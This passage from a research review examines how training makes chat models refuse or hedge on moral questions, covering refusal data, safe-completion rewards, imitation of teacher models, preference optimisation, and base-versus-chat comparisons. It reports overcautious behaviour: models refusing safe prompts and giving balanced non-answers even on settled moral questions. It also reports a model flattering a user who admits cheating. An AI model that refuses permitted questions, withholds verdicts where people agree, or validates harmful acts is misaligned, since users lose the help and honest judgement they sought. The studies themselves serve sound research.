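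The wording of the refusals matters too. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) divided each refusal into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and an explanation of what was wrong with the request. They trained base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, varying only the form of the answers.

| Training answers to harmful requests | Safe XSTest prompts answered by Llama 3.1 8B | Safe XSTest prompts answered by Mistral 7B |
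|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then explanation | 39% | 49% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 56% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 75% |

On two sets of plainly harmful requests, none of these models complied more than 6% of the time. Moving the stock refusal from the start of the answer to the end raised the share of safe prompts answered to 60% for both models. Explanations that named the harmful act also worked better than vague ones (80% versus 66% for Llama). Kim and Kim conclude that the stock phrase makes a model rely on superficial features of the request. The "complex issue" template also begins with a stock phrase and might spread from contested questions to settled ones in the same way, but their experiment did not include it.

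*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested whether Olmo 3 7B's decision to refuse draws on moral content in general or on harm alone. Using 42 pairs of matched requests, Reblitz-Richardson replaced part of the model's internal activity on one request with the corresponding activity from the other, then checked whether the tendency to refuse changed. Refusal responded to a signal of harm but made little use of the broader moral features that the model used to judge right and wrong. About three-quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside those features.

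If that is correct, training Olmo 3 to refuse should affect its answers about torturing cats, which involves harm, more than its answers about breaking a promise. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, refusal drew on broad moral content, so the same refusal data might affect answers to many more moral questions. The study is a single-author preprint, and only the Olmo result comes from the full causal test.

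There is some evidence that chat models refuse moral questions. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026), models had to predict numerical answers to a survey of values. Several sometimes refused, mostly on sensitive questions such as whether homosexuality or domestic violence is justifiable. People disagree about the first, but few would defend the second, so these refusals seem to depend more on how sensitive the topic is than on how much people disagree about it. However, Llama 3.1 8B also often refused a fairly neutral question about protecting the environment. The paper attributes the refusals to safety training, but it does not compare models with and without it.

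### Teaching models to decline opinions

Developers also deliberately train models to decline questions of opinion. The CoCoNot dataset (Brahman et al., 2024) covers both these questions and harmful requests. Its examples make up about 0.5% of the SFT data for Olmo 3, and only some of them concern opinions. The smallest amount of safety data tested in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* was the same proportion of the training data, but less than a hundredth as many examples.

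A model deliberately taught to decline opinions should do so even on harmless subjects, such as beauty or the best colour for a kitchen. If refusals instead spread by accident from harmful requests, they should be most common on questions that mention violence, drugs or sex, and rare on harmless subjects. The April 2022 assistant's reply about beauty therefore looks more like a learned disclaimer than a misplaced safety refusal.

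Deliberate training could also produce the "many perspectives" answer, without any unintended generalisation. If a model had learned to say that it has no opinions, training on ratings like those in PRISM, which favour arguments over disclaimers, would encourage it to add arguments on each side. If it had been taught to disclaim opinions on every moral question, it would also hedge on whether cruelty is wrong.

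### Safe partial answers in place of refusals

In August 2025, OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) described a training method that relies less on refusals. Refusal training had left even a strong commercial model, OpenAI's o3, dependent on how a request was worded. The paper illustrates this with two requests for the electrical details of igniting a pyrogen, a material used in fireworks. Both asked for the same information, but o3 gave full calculations in reply to one and flatly refused the other, which sounded more malicious.

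Under the new method, called safe-completion training, the model can answer fully, give general guidance without dangerous detail, or decline with a reason and an alternative. One automated judge scores how helpful the answer is (h) and another how well it follows OpenAI's safety policy (s), both from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s.

A flat refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it gets a low reward. In a hypothetical example, a flat refusal to answer a moral question scores 0.2 for helpfulness, a balanced answer 0.7 and a committed answer 0.9. If all three are perfectly safe, the committed answer gets the highest reward. If the safety judge counts a firm verdict on a sensitive subject as a minor violation and scores it 0.7, the committed answer's reward falls to 0.63 (0.9 × 0.7) and the balanced answer gets the highest reward. The method discourages refusal in either case, but its effect on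 hedging depends on how the safety judge scores verdicts.

Yuan and colleagues compared a safe-completion model with a refusal-trained model that differed only in its safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, and the rest were ties. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, beat o3 by a similar margin, but those two models also differed in many other ways.

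The published results do not show whether hedging changed. The main evaluation used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, on crime, erotic content, hate speech and private data. On its helpfulness scale, a flat refusal scored 1, general safety advice scored 2, and a partial answer or a useful alternative scored 3, so a model could improve its score by replacing refusals with cautious partial answers. OpenAI's policy sometimes requires such answers. For example, a user who asks about car thieves' most effective methods should get only a broad overview. A model that learned to be less specific on any sensitive subject might also give vaguer answers to moral questions, but the researchers did not test for this.

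### The missing experiment

Most studies of over-refusal (wrongful refusal) use measures that don't detect balanced answers. Xue and colleagues searched for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". The judge in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) checks only for unwarranted denials. XSTest contains no requests for a moral opinion, and its rules count any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, even if the answer is irrelevant. Kim and Kim came closer to measuring hedging, because their judge also rejected partial refusals and overly cautious answers, but they used it on questions such as how to blow up a balloon. *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* (2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a classification that separates automatic avoidance of a topic from a show of concern. No study appears to have varied only the refusal data and then counted balanced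 answers to moral questions.

Such an experiment would take fairly little compute with a small open model. The researcher would start from a base model whose training text contained no answers from chat models, and fine-tune several copies on the same general examples. One copy would get no refusals, and the others would get 300, 1,000 or 2,000 refusals of harmful requests. The researcher would add ordinary answers on unrelated subjects to keep every training set the same size. Another group of copies would learn to decline harmless questions of opinion, to distinguish evasiveness that was taught directly from evasiveness that spread from refusals of harmful requests. The researcher would then run preference optimisation both with and without a penalty for flat refusals, since the penalty is supposed to turn refusals into balanced answers.

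The test questions should be unlike anything in the refusal data and should include both contested and settled questions, and both emotional and dull ones. For example, whether it is wrong to return a borrowed book late is a settled, dull question, while whether it is wrong to be cruel to animals is settled but emotional. Judges would sort the answers into refusals, balanced answers, committed answers that express doubt, and committed answers that don't. Making the model choose one side would measure its own uncertainty. If two models each gave balanced answers 10% of the time, a test of 500 questions would seldom show a gap between them of more than about four percentage points by chance.

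If hedging spreads accidentally from refusal training, copies trained on more refusals should give more balanced answers, especially to emotional questions, whether or not people disagree about them. If only the copies trained to decline to give opinions hedge more, the hedging was taught deliberately. If no copy hedges more than the one trained without refusals, refusal data is unlikely to explain the "many perspectives" answer.

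An even easier test, which needs no training, would be to ask open moral questions of a model whose internal signal for refusal has been removed, and count the balanced answers. Reblitz-Richardson removed this signal from Olmo 3, which cut its refusal rate from 25% to zero but changed its score on moral judgments by only two points. That score measured whether the model approved or disapproved, not how often it withheld a verdict. If balanced answers were as common as before the removal, the habit of giving them would not depend on the refusal signal, though refusal data might still have helped create it during training.

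## Training experiments on copied answers and on preferences

The models in the *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* experiment were copying GPT-3.5's answers as well as learning to refuse. A student model could also learn to give balanced answers through copying alone, whatever caused the teacher model to give them.

SFT goes through the teacher's answer one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be only part of a word). For a prompt x and an answer with words y₁ to y_T, training reduces the quantity

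loss = −[ log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x, y₁) + … + log π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}) ],

where each π is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next word. The loss falls only when the teacher's words become more probable. Nothing in the formula depends on the student's own verdict. Even if the student gives a probability of 99% to the view that torturing a cat for fun is wrong, training on a template reply makes the template more likely.

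An example that opens with the template has the strongest effect on a student that would otherwise have answered plainly. If the student opens with the template with probability p, each such example raises the opening's score in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.95 for a student that would use the template 5% of the time and 0.4 for one that would use it 60% of the time. If the teacher uses the template in 80% of its answers to some kind of question, the loss is lowest when the student also uses it 80% of the time. The opening then shapes the rest of the answer, because the student predicts each word from the ones before it, and a list of views usually follows the template in the teacher's answers.

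A student model can also learn which moral questions its teacher answers without hedging. If the teacher condemns cruelty plainly and gives balanced answers only on questions like abortion, a training set with plenty of both will teach the student to do the same. If the set has few settled moral questions, the student may hedge on those too.

### Copying ChatGPT's style

In 2023 many researchers hoped to match ChatGPT cheaply by training open models on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Most of their data came from conversations users had posted online. They applied the loss only to ChatGPT's words.

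The table shows how closely the students matched ChatGPT's style as the amount of training text grew. The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt.

| Feature | LLaMA before training | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
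| Has an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

By the end, the student used lists almost as predictably as ChatGPT. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the students had not gained ChatGPT's knowledge. After training on the general conversations, the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a test of factual questions fell from 20% to 15%.

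Gudibande and colleagues also gave the students openings that tend to draw out toxic text. The more ChatGPT answers a student had been trained on, the less toxic its continuations were, which the researchers attribute to the student having learned to abstain as ChatGPT does. They did not measure hedging on moral questions, but a list of arguments followed by a summary is the kind of structure their students copied well.

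Narrow habits were easier to copy than general ability. After training on about 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, the same 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose to 27%, close to ChatGPT's 31%. A stock response to moral questions is an even narrower habit. Since a model trained this way can copy the wording without the knowledge behind it, its hedging may reveal very little about how sure it is.

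### Two teachers, two stances

Bhatia and colleagues measured the effect on stance directly by training the same base models on two sets of answers from other models. They used about 256,000 English conversations from WildChat, which records real users talking with GPT-3.5. They also used about 47,000 examples from Alpaca, mostly tasks, with answers from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The base models were Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion).

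The researchers saved copies of each model during training and asked every copy 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. Each copy answered each question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities.

On immigration, training on WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama 3 3B's answers by 38 percentage points. Training on Alpaca raised it by only 1 point and raised the supportive share by 15. The model trained on WildChat was close to its peak neutrality after 9% of the training steps, or about 69,000 conversations. The change may have come sooner, because the researchers saved a copy of the model only every 500 steps. Models trained on WildChat were also consistently more neutral on the other topics.

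The students' stances resembled those in their training data. Of the training conversations closest in meaning to the test questions, GPT-4o classified 72.3% of those in WildChat as neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca as supportive. Bhatia and colleagues think the models trained on WildChat were probably neutral because GPT-3.5, which wrote that dataset's answers, tended towards neutral replies and refusals.

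However, "neutral" covered any answer that avoided a stance. When the researchers sorted 500 of the neutral WildChat conversations, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced answers. So only about 27% of the relevant WildChat conversations were balanced, and about 45% were refusals. The paper doesn't give the split for the trained models, but if Llama 3 3B copied the split in the data, about 24 points of its 38-point rise were refusals and about 14 were balanced answers.

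Both teachers were OpenAI models, so copying doesn't always lead to balance, and the result depends on what the student copies. But the comparison can't show that the choice of teacher made the difference, because the datasets also differed in other ways. WildChat is more than five times as large as Alpaca, and its users often discussed politics, whereas Alpaca's prompts were mostly instructions for tasks. A cleaner test would give the same prompts to two teachers, one that hedges and one that doesn't, and train a student on each set of answers.

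The stance labels seem reasonably reliable. Two of the researchers agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of a sample of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label in 93% of 25,000 cases. The length limit is a bigger concern, because the models could write at most 256 tokens (somewhat under 200 words). A model that gave its arguments before its verdict might be cut off and labeled neutral. If WildChat taught the models to write longer answers, the limit would exaggerate the difference between the two datasets.

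Bhatia and colleagues also used GPT-4o to select test questions that involved values and allowed multiple perspectives. They therefore showed that SFT can make a model neutral on contested questions, but they did not test whether the neutrality spread to settled ones, such as whether cruelty for fun is wrong.

Less is known about copying between commercial models. The recipe for Olmo 3 lists the models that generated some of its training data, but most companies don't publish such a list. No public study appears to have traced balanced answers from one company's model to another's.

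### Ordinary preference data

In the second half of the experiment, Bhatia and colleagues continued training the SFT models with preference optimisation. They compared DPO with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the older method used for InstructGPT, and with SimPO (simple preference optimisation). Like DPO, SimPO works directly from pairs of answers, but it drops the comparison with the SFT model and requires the chosen answer's average log-probability per token to exceed the rejected answer's by a fixed margin.

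The researchers took about 61,000 preference pairs each from Anthropic's HH-RLHF and from UltraFeedback, a collection of model answers scored for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty.

They conclude that this stage changed stances little or not at all, but their figures for UltraFeedback are less clear-cut. With three methods tested on three topics (abortion, immigration and climate change), the neutral share fell in all nine cases, by between 5 and 24 percentage points. The largest fall, under SimPO on climate change, was nearly two-thirds the size of the rise that WildChat had caused on immigration. Ordinary preference data therefore did not make these models more neutral. Since most of WildChat's neutral answers were refusals, the training may mainly have removed refusals, which raters and AI judges often dislike.

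The changes were not larger partly because the chosen and rejected answers in most pairs had nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. The pooling argument predicts a gain for balance only when a balanced answer is compared with committed ones, so these datasets hardly test it.

### Pairs with opposite stances

To test whether stronger contrasts would have more effect, Bhatia and colleagues made their own pairs. They took 9,453 prompts from the two preference datasets and had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write two answers to each, one supporting a value and one opposing it. They made two versions of the training data, one that always marked the supportive answer as preferred and one that always marked the opposing answer as preferred.

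The table shows how the neutral share changed in Llama 3 3B after it had learned from WildChat, in percentage points.

| Method and preferred side | Immigration | Abortion |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, support preferred | −51 | −86 |
| DPO, opposition preferred | −40 | −85 |
| SimPO, support preferred | −12 | −40 |
| SimPO, opposition preferred | +5 | +5 |
| PPO, support preferred | +1 | +1 |
| PPO, opposition preferred | −6 | 0 |

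DPO almost eliminated neutral answers about abortion, whichever side the training favoured. None of the pairs was designed to include a neutral answer, so the training didn't directly penalise neutrality. The ideal formula suggests how this could happen. If a neutral answer's implied score lies halfway between those of the chosen and rejected sides, and the chosen side scores only half a point above it, training at β = 0.1 multiplies the chosen side's odds against neutrality about 150-fold. The experiment shows that DPO can reverse a habit of neutrality learned in SFT, at least in a small model.

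DPO affected neutrality very little with ordinary data but a lot with these pairs, so the content of the pairs must matter. The differences between methods are harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues attribute them to the methods' design, such as PPO's explicit penalty for drift. But they also set the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) 20 times as high for DPO as for PPO and SimPO, which may explain part of DPO's larger effect.

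Models sometimes became more neutral when training pushed them away from a view they already held. Training Qwen3 4B with DPO to prefer opposition to climate action cut its share of supportive answers by 37 points but raised its share of opposing answers by only 8. The share of neutral answers rose by 28. With SimPO, Qwen's share of supportive answers on gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights fell by 23 points, and that entire shift went to neutral answers. A developer who trained a model against one political slant could therefore make it more neutral without rewarding neutrality.

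These figures come from models first trained on WildChat. The paper also reports results for models first trained on Alpaca, but the changes in stance for Llama and Qwen are identical in every cell, which is almost certainly a copying error.

The synthetic pairs set support against opposition, never a balanced answer against a committed one. They cannot show what happens when raters prefer balance.

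### Rewarding neutral answers

*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (October 2026) includes a more direct test, though it concerns personal advice. The paper is about chat models that approve of whatever the user has done. To compare with their own remedy, the researchers trained Qwen3 8B with DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer was neutral towards the user's action. An AI judge supplied the labels.

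The researchers tested the models on general requests for advice and on users' statements describing harmful actions or intentions. The table shows how often the models explicitly expressed approval or criticism.

| Version of Qwen3 8B | General advice | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 11.5% | 15.7% |
| With "Be critical" added to the prompt | 25.3% | 51.1% |
| Trained to prefer neutral answers | 7.8% | 0.6% |
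| Trained to satisfy everyone affected | 28.2% | 85.5% |

Rewarding neutrality cut the odds of an explicit stance on harmful actions about 30-fold. Few people would defend these actions, so preference optimisation can make a model avoid taking a stance even where there is little disagreement. But the model was trained on statements of the same kind, so the experiment doesn't show that rewarding neutrality on contested questions would also make a model neutral on settled ones.

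The training also didn't necessarily produce balanced answers. One user admitted to cheating on his girlfriend, whom he didn't really love. The neutral model told him that his feelings were valid and that everyone goes through tough times. It didn't judge the cheating or describe how anyone else might see it. Across the harmful statements, this model accepted users' framing and validated their emotions far more often than the model trained with the researchers' own method. The researchers argue that users may take such a reply as approval, particularly if they expect a chat model to tell them when they are wrong.

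The training in the last row of the table made the model take explicit stances much more often, which one might not expect from the theory of pooled ratings. The model listed the people affected by each conflict, judged which of its candidate replies each of them would accept, and learned to prefer replies that everyone would accept. This did not lead to bland compromise because the procedure classified every reply as either endorsing the user or pushing back, with no neutral category. Where the user meant harm, the model judged that the victims would reject endorsement, which left only criticism.

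### Teaching balance with 132 answers

Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to training a model on the balanced answer itself. The Google researchers had four writers produce 300 answers to questions on controversial subjects, some taking a side and others describing several views. Annotators scored the answers from 0 to 5. An answer that covered only one perspective, or used insults, got 0 or 1, and an informative, well-written answer that treated the views fairly got 4 or more. A neutral but uninformative answer got less than 3, so one that said only that there are many perspectives would have scored low.

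The writers started from Wikipedia's neutrality policy but departed from it by not ranking scientific arguments above emotional or spiritual ones, because they wanted readers to understand the people who held each view. They also kept answers to one or two paragraphs, which made them somewhat less complete.

The researchers used 132 of the best answers for SFT on PaLM 2, an earlier Google model, and all 300 scored answers to train a reward model for reinforcement learning (RL). In the versions shown below, they adjusted only a small set of added parameters. They then used Gemini 1.5 to judge the models' answers to 1,190 new questions, some on subjects in the training set and others on 30 subjects outside it.

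| Training of PaLM 2 | Neutral answers, subjects in the training set | Neutral answers, new subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 43% |
| RL only | 49% | 51% |
| SFT only | 92% | 90% |
| SFT, then RL | 94% | 94% |
| No training, but an instruction to be neutral | 81% | 80% |
| SFT, then RL, with the instruction | 99% | 99% |

SFT on 132 answers more than doubled the share of neutral answers, and the habit carried over almost completely to new subjects. Copying a small number of balanced answers from a teacher model might therefore be enough to establish the habit, though people wrote the answers in this experiment. The training was also unusually concentrated, since by the published settings the model was trained on each answer nearly 400 times, with no other examples mixed in. The same answers would probably have much less effect in a modern SFT set of about two million.

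RL alone had a surprisingly small effect. It multiplied the odds of a neutral answer on the training subjects by only about 1.4, even though the reward model was trained on scores that explicitly favoured balance. The ideal formula gave a factor of about 1,400 in the invented example with two groups of raters.

A test of the untrained model helps explain the difference. The researchers generated ten answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest, which was neutral only 54% of the time on the training subjects. If every answer had an independent 40% chance of being neutral, more than 99% of these sets would contain at least one neutral answer. Either the untrained model almost never gave a neutral answer to some kinds of question, or the reward model often scored other answers above neutral ones. In both cases, RL would have had little chance to reinforce neutral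 answers. After SFT, RL mainly improved quality, raising the share of answers with supporting details from 51% to 69% and reducing the share of oversimplified answers from 37% to 12%.

Hoffmann and colleagues chose subjects that large parts of the population disagree on. They left out questions that science has settled and any that disputed people's dignity, so their experiment can't show directly whether the habit spreads to moral questions that people agree on.

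One of the new subjects was women's rights, which few Americans would reject outright, though they argue about what those rights include. The ten test questions on this subject included whether everyone should support women's rights. The fully trained model with the instruction failed the neutrality test on only 2 of the 300 questions about new subjects, so at least eight of its ten answers on women's rights counted as neutral. But the instruction told the model to be neutral, and these figures don't show whether it would have been as neutral on this subject without that instruction.

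### Evidence from Gemini

The models in these experiments were much smaller than today's leading models, or several years older. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026) reports a related result for the company's commercial models. The researchers gave Gemini's usual SFT to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining, the stage that produces a base model. On a range of safety tests, these models scored much like the finished products, which had also gone through the later training stages.

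The researchers had not expected this, and concluded that most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour seems to come from pretraining and SFT together rather than from later stages such as RL. Google DeepMind presents the work as informal and warns that it may not apply to other model families or future versions of Gemini. The tests concerned safety, so balanced answers could have a different origin. Still, the result agrees with what Bhatia and colleagues found for stances in small open models and what Hoffmann and colleagues found for neutrality in PaLM 2.

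Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, by the same team, reports that removing examples of other unwanted behaviours from SFT data often worked surprisingly poorly. The traits it analysed included expressing negative emotion and being confused about the date, and it discusses seven possible explanations for the failures. If balanced answers behave the same way, a developer could delete every reply containing "this is a complex issue" from the SFT data and still end up with a model that avoids conclusions, even if SFT is the main source of the habit.

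## Released models compared before and after training, and over time

Some companies publish a base model alongside the chat model they made from it. Both versions share the base model's training, so if only the chat version gives balanced answers, the habit probably comes from post-training. This comparison tests the rival explanation that models pick up the habit from encyclopaedias and textbooks, but it can't show which post-training step was responsible, because it covers everything the developer did between the two versions.

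### Llama 3.1 before and after post-training

Tam compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Meta had trained the chat version through several rounds of SFT, DPO and rejection sampling. In rejection sampling, the developer generates several answers to a prompt and keeps the best for further training. Tam gave both versions the openings of 84 sentences about contested political issues, historical events, science and everyday matters, and asked them to continue each one.

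| Opening | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion access in America should be... | "a right, not a privilege" | "A complex and sensitive topic", then arguments for and against |
| Medicare for All would... | "be a disaster for the American people" | A description of the proposal |
| Donald Trump's presidency was... | "a disaster for the environment" | The dates of his term, then a list of key aspects |
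| The Heritage Foundation promotes... | The conservative think tank's principles, in its own voice | A description of the think tank, then a numbered list |
| The best way to cook a steak is... | One method: searing, then finishing in the oven | "a matter of personal preference", then a list of methods |

The base model took sides, writing like a progressive campaigner on abortion and a Republican one on Medicare. It often adopted the voice that the opening suggested. For example, it wrote as "we" when the sentence began with the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group. The chat model wrote as an outsider in every case, but only its reply on abortion was strictly a balanced answer. Its replies on Medicare and Trump described their subjects without setting out opposing views.

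Tam treats the steak example as a control because both versions give similar practical advice, but the wording changed here too. The base model recommends a method, while the chat model first says that it depends on taste and then lists several. Tastes in steak do differ, and one example proves little. Still, the chat model's answer follows the same pattern as the reply on abortion, though steak is not a political subject.

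To put a number on the change, Tam used a probe, which is a simple formula that reads a property off a model's internal activity. Partway through its processing, at layer 18 of 32, Llama represents the text so far as a list of 4,096 numbers, h. Tam took 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and looked for the direction ω in this space that best separates Republicans' tweets from Democrats'. The partisan score of any text is then

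s = h · ω,

with higher scores for text that resembles Republicans' tweets. Given one tweet from each party, the probe scored the Republican's higher 93.5% of the time. Across the 84 openings, the standard deviation of the score was 0.235 in the base model and 0.07 in the chat model, less than a third as large.

This drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because Tam fitted the probe to the chat model. The same direction may mean something else in the base model, and Tam warns against reading the base model's scores as partisan. Even in the chat model, the score measures more than politics. The 84 openings averaged 0.169, well above the average Republican tweet's 0.080, although the replies did not lean right. Tam attributes this offset mainly to the tweets used in the analysis and to a formal style with numbered points, which Republicans in the sample used more. The narrower spread could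 therefore partly reflect the chat model's use of the same formal style for every subject, so the texts are more convincing evidence than the scores.

Based on a single small model, Tam concludes that post-training left the model's internal distinction between the parties intact but mostly stopped that distinction from affecting the text.

### The pre-training explanation

Llama's base model took a side when it continued the sentence on abortion. A model that had simply absorbed the neutrality of reference books should have continued it neutrally, so the strong version of the pre-training explanation fails for Llama's base model.

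However, the openings favoured partisan replies. "Abortion access in America should be" reads like a line from an opinion column, and a good predictor of text will continue it like one. Base models are also not always partisan. *Value Drifts* includes one that started out neutral on immigration.

A weaker version of the explanation could therefore still be true. The base model has learned to write in many styles, including that of an encyclopaedia, and post-training may only teach it to use that style whenever a user asks a question. The arguments on each side must also come largely from the base model's training text, since a few thousand post-training examples are unlikely to cover every topic. This fits what Neuman and colleagues inferred about the two stages.

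Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, raises a similar possibility about political leanings. He found clear leanings only in fine-tuned models, but base models often answered political questions incoherently, which could have hidden a leaning. The leaning might have come from the pretraining text and appeared only after politically neutral fine-tuning taught the model to answer coherently. A tendency towards balance could emerge in the same way.

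A researcher could test whether a base model already associates assistants with balanced answers by placing the same question on abortion in an encyclopaedia entry, a letter to a newspaper and a transcript of a conversation with a helpful assistant. If only the transcript produced balanced answers, the model would already have that association. In recent models, the association might come from chat models' answers in the training text.

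### Neutral answers in three model families

*Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) uses material from politicians' social media posts to compare the political stances of matched base and chat models from three families. Unlike Tam's test, it counts neutral answers directly.

| Model family | Neutral answers, base version | Neutral answers, chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma (Google) | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| Llama (Meta) | 0% | 11.4% |
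| Qwen (Alibaba) | 5.1% | 16.2% |

Three companies trained these models separately, and all the models became more neutral. For Gemma, the odds of a neutral answer grew about nine-fold. The paper suggests, without testing it, that developers may have been trying to make the models more neutral. More than three-quarters of the chat versions' answers were still not neutral, which is far from the uniform balance Tam describes. A model that continues a sentence freely can hedge more easily than one that must state a stance.

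The paper also measures how consistently a model answers across different prompts. Gemma's agreement fell from 60.8% in the base version to 49.5% in the chat version, but with neutral and "not sure" answers left out, it was almost the same in both, at 67.8% and 68.2%. With those answers left out, Qwen's agreement rose from 63.0% to 70.3%. Post-training does not seem to have made these models less consistent when they take a side. However, they may have become neutral on the questions where their answers were least consistent, and leaving out the neutral answers would hide this.

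### Post-training that pushes a model to one side

Other comparisons of base and chat models found a political shift instead of neutrality. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) placed models on the same scale as respondents to a survey of American voters. All three models tested moved sharply left after post-training. With the 2022 survey, they scored about −2.75 after post-training, compared with an average of −3.06 for strong Democrats.

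*Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also found that chat versions scored further left than their base versions, which scored around zero. A score near zero doesn't show that the base models gave balanced answers. Their answers were of poorer quality and their scores were very uncertain, and a model that gives left-wing answers half the time and right-wing answers the other half will also average zero.

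For the same reason, a model can become more neutral and more left-leaning at once. Suppose a base model gives 50 left-wing and 50 right-wing answers to 100 questions, and the chat version gives 60 left-wing, 20 neutral and 20 right-wing answers. If left-wing answers count as −1, neutral as 0 and right-wing as +1, the average moves from 0 to −0.4, even though a fifth of the answers are now neutral.

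Tam suspects that the leftward lean comes from tests that force a model to choose, and that it would disappear if the model could qualify its answer. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) makes this harder to accept as a full explanation, because it shows that a chat model can sound balanced and still describe one side more warmly. It measured the sentiment of models' replies about Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies, and compared three open base models with their chat versions. For neutrally worded questions, the gap in Biden's favour was 0.127 for the base models and 0.184 for the chat versions. For questions about the negative aspects of the policies, it was 0.012 for the base models and 0.117 for the chat versions.

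This lean could come from raters who mostly lean left or from the example answers used in SFT. The comparisons cannot separate these possibilities, and *Hidden Persuaders* leaves the question of which component was responsible to future work. A rule against taking sides would not produce the lean if models fully followed the rule. Pooling ratings from raters evenly split between the parties would not produce it either, because the two sides' answers would get equal scores.

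### "No" and inaction in moral dilemmas

Post-training may make a model lean towards one kind of verdict on moral dilemmas. In the first experiment in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), 285 Americans and four chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, considered 22 dilemmas. When a moral rule conflicted with weighing costs and benefits, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call omission bias, and they did so more than people did.

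In a second experiment, the researchers reworded the dilemmas and found that most models also tended to answer "no", whatever the question. A third experiment showed both biases again, using dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the bias towards "no" with a roommate who needs help while you are on an important call. A model may say "no" both when asked whether you should leave the call to help and when asked whether you should stay on it. The average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

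Cheung and colleagues then compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the chat version showed both biases strongly. The base version did not, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Centaur's result shows that fine-tuning does not create the biases by itself, so something in the training that makes a chat assistant seems to be responsible.

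Each "no" is a clear verdict, not a balanced answer, and a study that counted committed answers would count both. But together, the two replies about the roommate leave the user without advice, just as a list of views would. A cautious rater may also favor inaction for the same reason as a balanced answer, because an adviser who recommends nothing is harder to blame, though none of the experiments tested this.

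Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, point out that Cheung and colleagues measured omission bias with only 13 pairs of dilemmas, and they use 218 pairs in their own test. In one pair, a friend could put down a badly injured deer. The first question is whether you would ask the friend to do it, and the second is whether you would stop the friend, who is about to do it. Answering "no" both times leaves the deer alive in the first case and dead in the second, so the researchers count this as omission bias.

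| Family | Omission bias, smaller model | Omission bias, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 55% (12 billion parameters) | 30% (27 billion) |
| Llama 3.1 | 49% (8 billion) | 11% (70 billion) |
| Qwen3.5 | 27% (9 billion) | 17% (27 billion) |

The gap was even wider between two closed models, GPT-4o mini (45%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (6%). Gemini recommended acting both times in 23% of its pairs, which is equally inconsistent. All eight models were chat models, so being a chat model does not determine how strong the bias is.

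The researchers had chosen dilemmas on which a panel of simulated philosophers, from utilitarian to Kantian, reached opposite conclusions. The models' bias toward inaction averaged about 30% on these dilemmas and about 12% on a sample of those left out, so the models favored inaction more often where moral theories conflict.

In this test "no" always means inaction, so a model biased towards the word "no" would get the same score as one biased towards doing nothing. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these biases by varying the question's wording, the order of the options and their labels. In 1.35 million trials with ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, the largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the answer word and its position. Several of the newest models seemed unbiased when Huang flipped the question, but the finer test revealed a bias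 towards one kind of verdict that the flip had hidden. Some of the bias that Cheung and colleagues found could therefore come from the answers' wording and position, and have little moral content.

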